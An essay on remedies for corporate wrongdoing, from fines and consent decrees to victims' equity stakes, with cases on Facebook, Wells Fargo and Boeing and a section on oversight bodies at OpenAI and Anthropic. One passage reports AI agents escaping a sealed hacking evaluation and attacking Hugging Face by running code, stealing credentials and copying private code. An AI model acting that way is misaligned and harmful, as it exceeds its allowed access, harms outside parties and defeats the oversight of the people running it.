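Fines on large companies are often tiny compared with the companies' value. Coffee reports figures from law professor Brandon Garrett, who studied corporate prosecutions between 2001 and 2012. Fines on public companies averaged 0.04% of their stock market value, or 0.09% including restitution and the surrender of illegal profits. For a company worth $50 billion, 0.04% is $20 million. In one of Garrett's studies, the company paid no criminal fine in 47% of the 255 criminal cases.

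These percentages probably understate what the companies paid, because regulators often collect more than prosecutors do. BNP Paribas, a French bank that broke US rules on dollar trading, paid $8.9 billion, of which only $4 billion was a criminal fine. The percentages are also a poor measure of deterrence, since a small fine may be enough to deter a small offence by a very large company.

Comparisons between penalties and gains are more useful, but rare. Coffee cites a newspaper's finding that BNP paid 27 to 30 cents per dollar of alleged gains. This would put BNP's gains at about $30 billion, which seems far too much for one bank to earn from illegal transactions. The ratio may instead compare the penalty with the value of those transactions, in which case BNP could have paid more than it gained. Coffee's other example is Standard Chartered, which paid $674 million after breaking sanctions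 on Iran. Garrett puts its gains at $7 billion, so it paid less than 10 cents per dollar gained.

If Standard Chartered had a one in four chance of getting caught, the fine would have had to be $28 billion to cancel its gain. Coffee thinks a fine that large would almost certainly have bankrupted the bank, so he would collect such fines in shares.

Share prices seldom fall when governments announce even record penalties. In 2019 Facebook's shares rose 1.8% on the day it agreed to pay $5 billion over privacy violations. Investors may have expected a fine of about that size, marked the shares down months earlier and been relieved by the announcement, so the rise doesn't mean the penalty was painless. But $5 billion was also only slightly more than a month of Facebook's revenue.

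### Losing customers' trust

Companies may lose more from the scandal than from the fine. In 1993, Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott studied 132 cases of corporate fraud and found that damage to the companies' reputations cost them far more than the legal penalties. The losses came when news of the case first broke, as investors realised that customers might leave and the company would earn less.

Coffee, who describes this research, notes that the cases date from before the United States raised its penalties for companies, so fines may now account for more of the total. He adds that a falling share price is not always a punishment, since investors may simply have learned that the company was never as profitable as it looked.

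Concern for reputation also protects a company's customers much better than it protects outsiders. A bank that cheats its customers may lose them, but most of the people in Clearview's database were never its customers, so they had no business to take elsewhere. The police forces that buy its searches may not mind how it collected the photographs. A stake or a court order therefore matters more when a company harms outsiders.

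Pollution may be an exception. Coffee cites a 2005 study of environmental law by Andrew Miller as evidence that criminal penalties deter better than civil ones, and suggests this may be especially true for pollution because the press watches it closely. Fines can therefore restrain companies in some fields, probably most where outsiders can see the harm and trace it to the company responsible.

### Facebook's privacy orders

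In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, charged Facebook with eight privacy violations. Facebook settled by accepting an order that barred it from misleading users about privacy and required it to run a reasonable privacy programme.

The order did not stop the deception, according to the FTC (2019). Four months after it became final, Facebook stopped warning users on its main privacy page that their friends' apps could collect their data. It kept sharing such data with some developers until at least June 2018, nearly six years into the order, even when users had chosen stricter settings.

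The FTC responded with the $5 billion penalty and a stricter order lasting 20 years. Facebook had to create an independent privacy committee on its board and review the privacy risks of every new product. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, must personally certify every quarter that the company is complying, and could face civil or criminal penalties for a false certification. An outside assessor, whom the FTC can approve or remove, reports to the board committee every quarter and must gather evidence independently of management. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement.

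Facebook, now Meta, spent heavily on compliance. A spokesperson said its investment in its privacy programme since 2019 would reach $5 billion by the end of 2023, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides With FTC In Fight With Meta Over Teens' Data*.

In 2023 the FTC accused Meta of breaking the new order too, and proposed to ban the company from making money from young people's data and to limit its use of facial recognition (The Record, *Meta loses court bid seeking to stop FTC from reopening privacy order*). Meta denied the allegations and argued that only a court could change the order. The judge who had approved the settlement in 2020 thought he no longer had power over it, but an appeals court revived Meta's challenge in May 2025 (MediaPost, *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*). The FTC's commissioners had decided in 2024 that they could make the changes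 themselves (FTC, *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*). Meta has kept arguing that only the court has power over the settlement (Law360, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*).

This delay benefits Meta because it can continue the disputed practices while the lawyers argue. By April 2026, the possible restrictions included a ban on using minors' data to train AI, according to *US FTC fights Meta's fresh attempt to stop reopening* (Yuan and Swift, 2026).

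State governments got faster results by taking Meta to trial. On 26 August 2026, with Zuckerberg due to testify, Meta settled child safety claims by 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. It agreed to pay up to about $17 billion, roughly three months' profit, according to *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026). It also agreed to limit notifications to teenagers at night and during school hours, turn off video autoplay by default and accept some independent oversight, but it gave up no shares or board seats.

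The people a settlement is meant to protect may dislike its terms. In *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement is a Bad Deal for Teens* (Greene, 2026), a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that all users, including adults, will have to go through age checks. A free speech advocate told Jackson that users may have no legal way to block or change the settlement. It is too early to know whether the settlement makes teenagers safer.

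An agency can also stop wanting to enforce its own consent decree. In September 2026 the FTC and TikTok asked a judge to approve a deal that would have cancelled an earlier decree on children's privacy, but the judge refused, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026).

### A limit on Wells Fargo's growth

Wells Fargo opened about 3.5 million accounts that its customers did not want or need. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve, which supervises large banks, ordered it to improve its management and controls. Until it did, its total assets could not exceed their level at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion. No bank had faced such a cap before, according to Value the Markets' *Fed lifts restrictions placed on Wells Fargo in 2018*. The bank also had to replace four directors that year.

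A growth cap costs a company more the longer the company takes to improve. Suppose the bank would otherwise have grown by 5% a year and earned 1% on the extra assets. With these invented figures, the cap would have cost it about $1 billion in the first year, $8 billion in the seventh and $30 billion over the seven years. Like a penalty paid in shares, the cap takes no cash from the bank, so it is unlikely to make the bank insolvent, and the cost falls mainly on shareholders. Customers might also suffer if the bank has to turn away deposits or refuse loans, and none of the money the bank loses goes to the people it cheated.

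The bank had to have an independent firm review its work before it could grow again, and the Federal Reserve made its own assessment. The Fed removed the cap on 3 June 2025, after more than seven years (Federal Reserve, 2025). The bank's shares surged (Bloomberg, *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth*, 2025). The rest of the order ended on 5 March 2026, after a second outside review (Federal Reserve, 2026). This left the bank with no public consent orders against it for the first time in at least 15 years (Bloomberg, *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years*, 2026).

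While the cap was in force, regulators still penalised the bank over mortgages and car loans. In a letter to the Federal Reserve, House Financial Services Committee Democrats also listed a $35 million fine for failing to act in the interest of investment clients. Some of this misconduct may have started before 2018.

The best evidence that the bank improved is that several regulators and outside reviewers eventually accepted its work. Regulators ended at least seven other orders against it in the first five months of 2025. That may reflect better management, but so many decisions so close together could also mean that regulators had become more lenient. Either way, the bank had a strong reason to finish the work.

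### Boeing's broken agreement

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, because two employees had misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about a flight control system. On the same day, the prosecutors signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which they would drop the charge if Boeing kept its promises.

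Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion and to run a programme to prevent fraud. About 70% of the money went to airlines and $500 million to the victims' families, leaving a penalty of $243.6 million, according to DW's *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle US criminal probe* (2021). Prosecutors did not ask for a monitor. PubKGroup reported that they blamed specific people and did not think the misconduct was widespread. Coffee thinks Boeing gave prosecutors its former chief test pilot, Mark Forkner, as someone to blame in order to win the agreement. A jury acquitted Forkner in 2022.

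In May 2024 prosecutors found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up and enforce the promised programme, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Boeing agreed to plead guilty and accept an independent monitor for three years. OPB (2025) reported that Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea in December 2024 because he feared diversity policies would make race a factor in choosing the monitor.

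Under a new administration, prosecutors then agreed to drop the charge. The Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) required Boeing to pay another $243.6 million penalty and $444.5 million to the families, about $1.3 million for each person killed. Boeing also had to spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety over a period that had begun in July 2024. A consultant chosen by Boeing replaced the monitor, according to Fortune (2025). Boeing therefore avoided both a conviction and a monitor after breaking its first agreement.

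O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025, although he agreed with the families that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability". According to a Reason (2025) article by one of the families' lawyers, he noted that prosecutors had previously thought Boeing's culture bad enough to justify a guilty plea and a monitor. But he found no bad faith by the prosecutors, who had given real reasons for the dismissal.

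The families had a legal right to discuss the case with prosecutors but no power over the outcome. In 2021 prosecutors violated even that right by negotiating without them. The Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that a video call in May 2025 had met the prosecutors' duty to confer with the families, and that the court could not review whether dropping the charge served the public. The agreement requires Boeing's directors to meet with the families once, but not to act on what they hear.

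Prosecutors said Boeing had made meaningful improvements since 2021, including giving its compliance staff more independence. They also relied on the FAA's promise to continue the closer supervision it began in January 2024. The FAA's supervision may be the more important safeguard, since Boeing's obligations to prosecutors normally last only two years.

### When monitoring works

The three companies' promises differed in how easily they could be checked. Anyone who could read Wells Fargo's accounts could tell whether its assets had grown past the $1.95 trillion cap. Deciding whether Facebook had a "reasonable" privacy programme, or whether Boeing had done enough to prevent fraud, required a judgment about how a huge organisation worked. Knoa's ban on opioid promotion is closer to Wells Fargo's cap in this respect.

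Wells Fargo also lost money for every year it failed to satisfy the Federal Reserve. With Facebook and Boeing, the government had to discover a breach and then begin a new negotiation or lawsuit, and the company could carry on in the meantime. Orders probably work better when the company stays under a costly restriction until it can show that it has improved.

A monitor can help with vague promises, but only by finding out what the company is doing and reporting it to someone who will act. Purdue had five years of outside checks after its first guilty plea and broke the law throughout. That is one famous failure, though, and monitors who prevented misconduct would have received little news coverage.

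Better evidence about internal compliance programmes might help monitors decide what to look for. Companies have a strong incentive to adopt these programmes because, by some estimates, they can reduce a fine by up to 95%. But Coffee reports that the research is weak and has not linked particular features to better conduct. Eugene Soltes, a Harvard business professor who examined several multinational companies' internal records, estimated that each company recorded at least two cases of misconduct a week. Few of these cases become public, so a monitor with access to internal records could learn much more than a prosecutor who waits for a scandal.

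### Comparing the remedies

No study appears to compare these remedies on similar cases, and the companies that receive each remedy differ to begin with. Victims usually accept shares when a company can't pay in cash, while large fines go to companies that can. Prosecutors are more likely to demand a monitor when they think misconduct is widespread, so if monitored companies reoffended more often than others, the reason might be that they already had more misconduct.

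The table therefore compares how the remedies work, using the cases above where they are relevant. Fines paid in shares are untested, so that row is based on theory.

| Remedy | Who bears the cost | Effect on solvency | Speed of compensation | Power to stop the conduct | Who watches afterwards | Main way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash fine | Owners, sometimes staff and lenders | Weakens it | Fast, if victims receive the money | None directly | Nobody | Too small to deter |
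| Consent decree | Owners, through lost business | Usually small | None by itself | Strong for the acts it names | Court or agency | Vague terms, slow enforcement |
| Monitor | Owners, through fees | Small | None | Only by reporting | The monitor, for a few years | Nobody acts on the reports |
| Growth cap | Owners, through lost growth | Usually small | None | Indirect | Regulator | Regulator lifts it too early |
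| Payment per unit sold | Mostly customers | Small while sales last | Steady, over decades | Reduces sales | Whoever receives the money | Recipients protect the company |
| Fine in new shares, sold at once | Owners | None | Fast for a listed company | None directly | Nobody | No ready buyers for a private company |
| Stake without votes | Owners | None | Years, if ever | None | Settlement master, for money only | Conduct stays the same |
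| Majority stake in a victims' trust | Old owners | Helps, if it replaces debts | Slow and uncertain | Strong, through the board | Trustees, until they sell | Trustees put money first |
| Foundation that owns the company | Old owners | Helps, if it replaces debts | Needs cash from elsewhere | Strong, through the board | Foundation | Unclear priorities |
| Minority board seats | Almost nobody | None | None | Weak | The victims' directors | Other directors outvote them |

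### Combining a stake with other remedies

A stake is most useful for paying victims when the company is short of cash, which fines and decrees often can't do. A decree is better at stopping particular acts, so the two combine well. Clearview faced both, but in separate cases.

Negotiating the victims' stake and the conduct rules together would show the trade-off between payment and safety. Suppose a company is worth $200 million but would be worth only $120 million if it gave up a harmful product. A 23% stake is worth $46 million in the first case and $27.6 million in the second. Keeping the payment at $46 million would take a stake of about 38%. Lawyers should therefore settle the conduct rules before the percentage, or the rules will reduce what the victims receive.

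Whoever holds the shares should not also enforce the decree. A victims' trust with a 38% stake would lose $3.8 million each time it enforced a rule that reduced the company's value by $10 million. The states that received tobacco payments faced a similar conflict when they helped Philip Morris with its appeal bond. A court or regulator with no financial interest in the company can enforce the rules more freely.

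Shares could also make it costlier to break a decree. When the company signed the decree, it could place new shares with a neutral holder, who would give them to a victims' fund if the company broke the rules. A 5% block of Coffee's $20 billion company would be worth $1 billion, and a second breach could cost the company more. The company would know the penalty in advance and could pay it without using up its cash. But Meta's long dispute with the FTC suggests a company would fight any finding that triggered the transfer. The decree would need precise rules and someone who could decide quickly whether the company had broken them.

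A monitor and a victims' director could strengthen each other. Facebook's assessor already reports to a committee of the board. If victims had a director on such a committee, she would regularly receive evidence from someone management did not control, and the monitor's reports would reach at least one person with a strong reason to follow them up.

A cap on a company's growth works better alongside cash compensation than alongside shares, because victims who own part of the company also lose when it can't grow. In the Clearview settlement, a cap would have reduced the value of the stake on which the whole payment depended. A class that had already been paid in cash could have asked for a cap without reducing its own compensation.

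## Foundations, trusts and public stakes at AI developers

Courts and regulators impose most of the remedies above after a company has done harm. At OpenAI and Anthropic, people who are not acting as investors already choose most or all of the board. Neither company set this up to compensate anyone, but both have separated votes from profits, much like the special safety share suggested earlier for PG&E. They therefore offer some evidence of how such a share would work.

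### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a business in 2019 to raise money. It later proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but changed the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California stepped in, according to the Delaware Attorney General (2025). In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation.

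OpenAI's *Our structure* reports that the Foundation then held 26% of the Group, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. If the Group issues new shares to others, the Foundation's percentage shrinks but it keeps its control, which comes from separate Class N shares. While the Foundation holds those shares, it alone appoints the Group's directors and can replace them at any time.

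The Foundation also has a warrant that will give it more shares if the Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The Group was worth about $500 billion in October 2025, so it would have to be worth at least $5 trillion. Like the Mallinckrodt trust's warrants, this one gives the Foundation some reason to favour risky growth.

The Foundation has a strong financial reason to want OpenAI to prosper. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that valued the Foundation's equity at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025 and its rights to further shares at another $26.8 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticised the restructuring, put the stake at close to $200 billion by September 2026. At that valuation, a 10% fall in OpenAI's value would cost the Foundation about $20 billion. By comparison,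 the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion on its work over the year from March 2026.

### What the attorneys general obtained

Attorneys general supervise charities, so they could have fought the restructuring. They let it go ahead in return for 20 concessions. The most important, in the agreement published by the California Attorney General (2025), is that the Group's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' profits, when they decide questions of safety and security. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can outdo people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. The concession gives directors a rule for choosing between the company's aims, at least on safety, whereas Knoa Pharma's purpose clause has no such rule. Because the Foundation is a shareholder, the directors may not consider its gains in these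 decisions either.

The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee has a right to approve the Group's actions on these questions. It can stop the Group from releasing a model, even one that falls within the company's own risk limits. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is not a director of the Group but can attend all the Group's board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

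The Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or create most kinds of new shares that vote on directors. The Group must also publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission. The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change in the mission or in who controls the Group.

The agreement gives people harmed by OpenAI's products no role in enforcing it, and the Foundation's directors can choose to give up the Class N shares. OpenAI also has not said publicly which decisions count as "safety and security". A decision to release a more flirtatious chatbot, for example, might count as a safety question or simply as product design.

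In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the coalition Not For Private Gain judged the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the first plan. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, who also objected to the Clearview settlement, called the nonprofit's control "illusory". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that he saw no evidence the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

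Others thought the Foundation had received too little. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair exchange would have left it with more than half of the shares, and OpenAI replied by pointing to the warrant. More shares would have given the Foundation more money to spend but no more control, since it already chooses the whole board.

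### How the staff defeated the board in 2023

The nonprofit's control failed its best-known test before any of these terms existed. On 17 November 2023, its board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had full legal authority to do this, and investors had no vote.

But nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Many of the employees also stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

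A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal blamed a breakdown of trust, not concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products, so the crisis wasn't clearly a conflict between safety and revenue. But it matters for any plan to give injured people control of an AI developer. The victims' trust that took over Manville kept the company's factories, but much of an AI developer's value lies in its researchers, who can leave for a competitor within days if they dislike what the new owners do.

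### What the safety committee has done

Kolter testified about the committee's work in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said the committee had twice formally requested delays to models and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He reported no resistance from the company. This is the best evidence that a body without a duty to shareholders can slow an AI developer down. But the public does not know which models were involved or how long the delays lasted. A delay of a few days would have cost OpenAI little, so the testimony doesn't show what would happen if a delay were expensive.

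A harder test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed test environment during an evaluation of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. According to Not For Private Gain, about 700 AI agents took part. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took a week to realise its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

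OpenAI had seen warning signs. On 27 June its staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that they did not need to stop it. On 4 July agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed its hacking evaluations three days later, without running the systems it uses to monitor models' reasoning.

It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about these warnings. It has authority over the development of models as well as their release, but it can act only on what it learns. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the business "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", although the nonprofit has the power to stop the company's releases.

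OpenAI responded in August by slowing some of its training and promising new safeguards, and it restarted its largest training run on 28 August. The committee is overseeing the investigation. On 9 September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as a second director who does not also sit on the Group's board. The agreement required this appointment by late October. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the company's first year under the agreement, points out that the Foundation's other nine directors still serve on both boards.

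OpenAI filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public, according to *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* (Grinstein, 2026). Not For Private Gain wants the company to confirm that the Foundation's voting rights and the committee's powers will remain in place after the sale.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is also a public benefit company. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, that lets it elect and remove some of the directors. The number of directors it could elect rose at certain dates and funding milestones. Anthropic says the trust has five trustees and rules designed to insulate them from any financial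 interest in the company. The trustees elect their own successors.

Shortly before Anthropic went public, the Trust could elect four of the seven directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous loops (2026), reports that one of those four seats was vacant and that the chief executive could break ties. The chief executive would therefore have decided any vote in which the Trust's three directors opposed the other three. A vacant seat can thus deprive a trust of its majority, just as vacant seats on the Renova Foundation's board left victims without a say.

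Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that several of the company's suppliers also bought shares, including Google, which bought about $10 billion worth. Anthropic's October filing with securities regulators set up five classes of common stock and offered only one for sale, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A single special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while the Trust elects most of the directors (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

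Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the Trust by voting. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, overruled their board by threatening to leave. Before the share sale, nobody could convert the Trust's special stock into ordinary shares without the Trust's consent. Any other way around the Trust was presumably in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

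There appears to be no public record of the Trust using, or declining to use, its power over directors to put safety ahead of revenue. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. He also reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow the pace of AI development unless the rest of the industry does. If competition sets the pace, giving trustees or victims control of one company may do little to slow it.

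Defenders of the public benefit company say it gives directors room to refuse money. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, the law professor Stavros Gadinis says Elon Musk offered so much for Twitter that its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit company, he says, could have considered more than the price. Experts in the same article say Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says the real test will come when that benefit "becomes costly".

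### Nobody chosen by the people at risk

Neither the Foundation nor the Trust has a member chosen by people whom AI has harmed or may harm. Both pick members for their expertise. According to Anthropic, the Trust's chair praised one recent trustee's background in "law, governance, and international affairs". In October 2026 the Trust added Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

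The foundations and trusts at AI developers are supposed to act for humanity as a whole, which includes everyone who benefits from AI. Suppose a new model would save 100 million people an hour a week but help criminals defraud 10,000 people of their savings. Someone acting for humanity might reasonably approve its release, while someone acting for the 10,000 would ask for better safeguards first, or at least a fund to repay them.

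### Proposals for public stakes

Several politicians and companies want the public to own part of the industry directly. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax paid in shares, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The tax would apply once a company's AI sales reached $200 million a year. A public fund would hold the shares and pay out 5% of its value annually.

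Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The 5% payout would come to $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million people. Payments of that size would leave little for the health care, education and housing that the bill also mentions.

Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares and use those votes to block decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate the commissioners from a list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The bill would reserve four of the seven seats, one each for labour interests, AI safety expertise, privacy interests and public safety, according to its summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Of these proposals, this one comes closest to representing people at risk, although those people would not choose the commissioners.

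Half of a company's ordinary shares may not carry half of its votes. The tax would take shares in exact proportion to those outstanding, which might include some from a class with extra votes. But Anthropic's founders hold their votes through one share, and it's unclear how the government would take half of it. If the fund received half of everything else, it would have only about 25% of the general votes, and the Trust would still elect most of the directors.

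OpenAI reportedly made a much smaller offer, proposing to give the US government between 1% and 5% of its shares to start a public wealth fund, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. It suggested that other AI companies give stakes too. OpenAI has not said whether it would issue new shares or hand over existing ones, and Not For Private Gain raises the concern that they might come from the Foundation. If new shares made up 5% of the enlarged total, the Foundation's 26% holding would fall to 24.7%. If the Foundation supplied the whole 5%, its holding would fall to 21% and other investors' holdings would not change.

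The bill's summary says Anthropic has also proposed national wealth funds with stakes in AI. Vice President JD Vance said President Trump supports giving Americans a stake in AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware. Trump's government already owns part of the chipmaker Intel, having taken about 10% of the company in 2025. That stake is mainly financial because the government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

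| Holder | Share of value | Power over the company | Who chooses the holder's members |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% in October 2025, plus a warrant | Appoints the whole board | Its own directors |
| Anthropic's Trust | Almost none | Elects most directors | Its own trustees |
| Sanders's proposed fund | 50% | Votes its shares, but special shares could outweigh them | President and Senate |
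| OpenAI's proposed gift | 1% to 5% | Too few shares to decide much | Federal government |

### Arguments over public ownership

Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reports that 69% of survey respondents supported making AI companies give half of their stock to a public fund. But Roll Call (2026) judged Sanders's bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

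Some analysts warned that the tax would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad, Columbia Gorge News reported. The bill would still tax a company that moved abroad if its management stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders stayed the same. That might keep existing companies from leaving, but it would not stop founders from starting new ones abroad. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) argues that AI companies differ too much from the industries behind the wealth funds of Norway and Alaska that Sanders cites. One difference is that oil fields can't move to another country.

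Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the government would control the companies and have an incentive to keep them from failing. The tobacco settlement gives some support to the concern about incentives, since states helped Philip Morris even though the settlement money was about 1% of their revenue or less. Sanders's fund would pay out an amount equal to about 5% of federal spending, so the federal government might protect AI companies more strongly than the states protected Philip Morris. The bill forbids using the fund's money for bailouts, but Congress could rescue a company with other money.

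States could also enforce the law against AI developers, and a federal fund would give the states no shares of their own to protect. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over user safety, data practices and child protection (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*).

Companies may have their own reasons to offer shares. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want protection from regulation and Chinese competition. A 5% stake would be a low price for that protection if it made the government less willing to restrict them.

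Supporters reply that public ownership has aims beyond making money. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics of government stakes overlook their "civic dividends". Sanders likewise wants Americans to be able to slow AI down. A fund that voted in the interest of the whole public would resemble the cautious owners in the earlier model, who receive half the profit and bear all the harm, but a fund that voted mainly with next year's dividend in mind would behave like any other investor.

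### Sharing gains or paying for harm

Most of these proposals would share the gains from AI but do little to compensate people it has harmed. Under an equal dividend, someone who lost their savings to AI-assisted fraud would receive the same $1,000 as someone who made a fortune from AI shares.

One of Sanders's arguments, that companies built AI from the creative work of tens of millions of people, resembles a legal claim. The Clearview class made a similar argument about their faces when they sued for unjust enrichment. But the fund would pay no more to a novelist whose books were used to train a model than to someone who had never published anything.

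A universal tax would not deter harm either. A company can avoid an equity fine by behaving well, but Sanders's tax would take half of a company whether it was careful or reckless. The tax could also make it harder for injured people to collect damages. If a court ordered a company to pay $10 billion, a fund that owned half the company would lose about $5 billion. Congress would then have a financial reason to limit such awards, just as states had a financial reason to cap appeal bonds for cigarette makers.

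A legislature could avoid some of these problems by tying the size of the stake to harm. The fund might start with 5% of each large developer and receive another 5% whenever a court found that the company had recklessly caused widespread injury. The fund could sell the additional shares and pay the injured people before adding to the public dividend. Careful companies would then keep more of their stock, and victims would not have to wait for the company to grow to be paid.

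## Which harms by AI developers the remedy could fit

A legislature that tied stakes to harm, or a judge reviewing a settlement, would have to decide which injuries a stake can deal with. Four tests help:

1. Can a court identify the injured people? If not, nobody can hold shares for them or choose their representatives.
2. Is the harm ongoing? Votes are useful only if the company can still hurt someone.
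3. Can the company pay in cash? If it can, victims will usually prefer money that doesn't depend on the company's growth.
4. Could the harm exceed the company's value? If so, even all its shares would be too small a penalty.

A stake fits best when the company has too little cash to pay for the harm but is worth more than the harm. This is common for AI startups and rare for large developers.

| Harm | Can a court identify the injured? | Ongoing? | Can the company pay in cash? | Could harm exceed its value? | Use for a stake |
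|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and likeness | Often | Yes, while the company uses the data | Large developers can | Sometimes, at a startup | Good at startups |
| Copyright | Usually | If the copying continues | Large developers can | Sometimes, at a startup | Good at some startups |
| Chatbot injuries | Yes | Yes, for other users | Large developers can | Unlikely at a large developer | Small |
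| Job loss | Rarely | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Very small |
| Catastrophe | Perhaps not | Perhaps | No | Yes | None afterwards |

### Privacy and likeness

Clearview passed most of these tests, although it could not name most of the people in its database. A company can find injured people much more easily if they have accounts with it. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes many new suits against the company, including a proposed class action in October 2026 over its collection of children's data. OpenAI could contact many of the affected users, but it could also pay them in cash.

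Likeness claims against startups look more promising. A performer whose voice a company has cloned is easy to identify, and the harm continues as long as the company sells the voice.

### Copyright

Anthropic's settlement with authors is the best example of a rich developer paying cash. In 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a chatbot on copyrighted books was legal but that Anthropic had wrongly taken millions of books from pirate websites. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and another judge gave final approval in July 2026. That is about $3,000 a book, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of the 482,000 books covered, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

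A trial could have cost much more. US law allows up to $150,000 in damages for each work that someone deliberately infringes, which comes to $72 billion for 482,000 books. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025, so the worst outcome would have cost about 40% of its value, compared with 0.8% for the settlement.

With hindsight, the authors would have done better with shares. $1.5 billion of Anthropic shares would have nearly doubled in value by February 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion. But the authors couldn't have known this, and many would have disliked depending on the success of a chatbot that might compete with them. A settlement could pay cash by default and let claimants choose shares instead. Votes would have helped little, because the piracy was over and Alsup had found the training lawful.

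A stake makes more sense at a company like Suno, which generates songs from written prompts. In October 2026 the music company Reservoir sued Suno over more than 1,050 songs, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno and Anthropic sued by Reservoir over songs by Joni Mitchell* (2026). At the maximum award of $150,000 per song, Suno would owe about $158 million. That is most of the $250 million it raised in November 2025, but only about 6% of the $2.45 billion at which investors then valued it.

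Bloomberg reported in June 2025 that the three largest record companies wanted licence fees and a small amount of equity from the startups Suno and Udio as part of a settlement. Warner settled with Suno that November, but there is no public record of whether it received any shares. Suno agreed in the settlement to retire its earlier models, and in September 2026 it launched replacements developed with Warner and other music companies (Constantin, 2026, *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*). Customers can easily check whether Suno still offers an old model, so this promise is simple to enforce.

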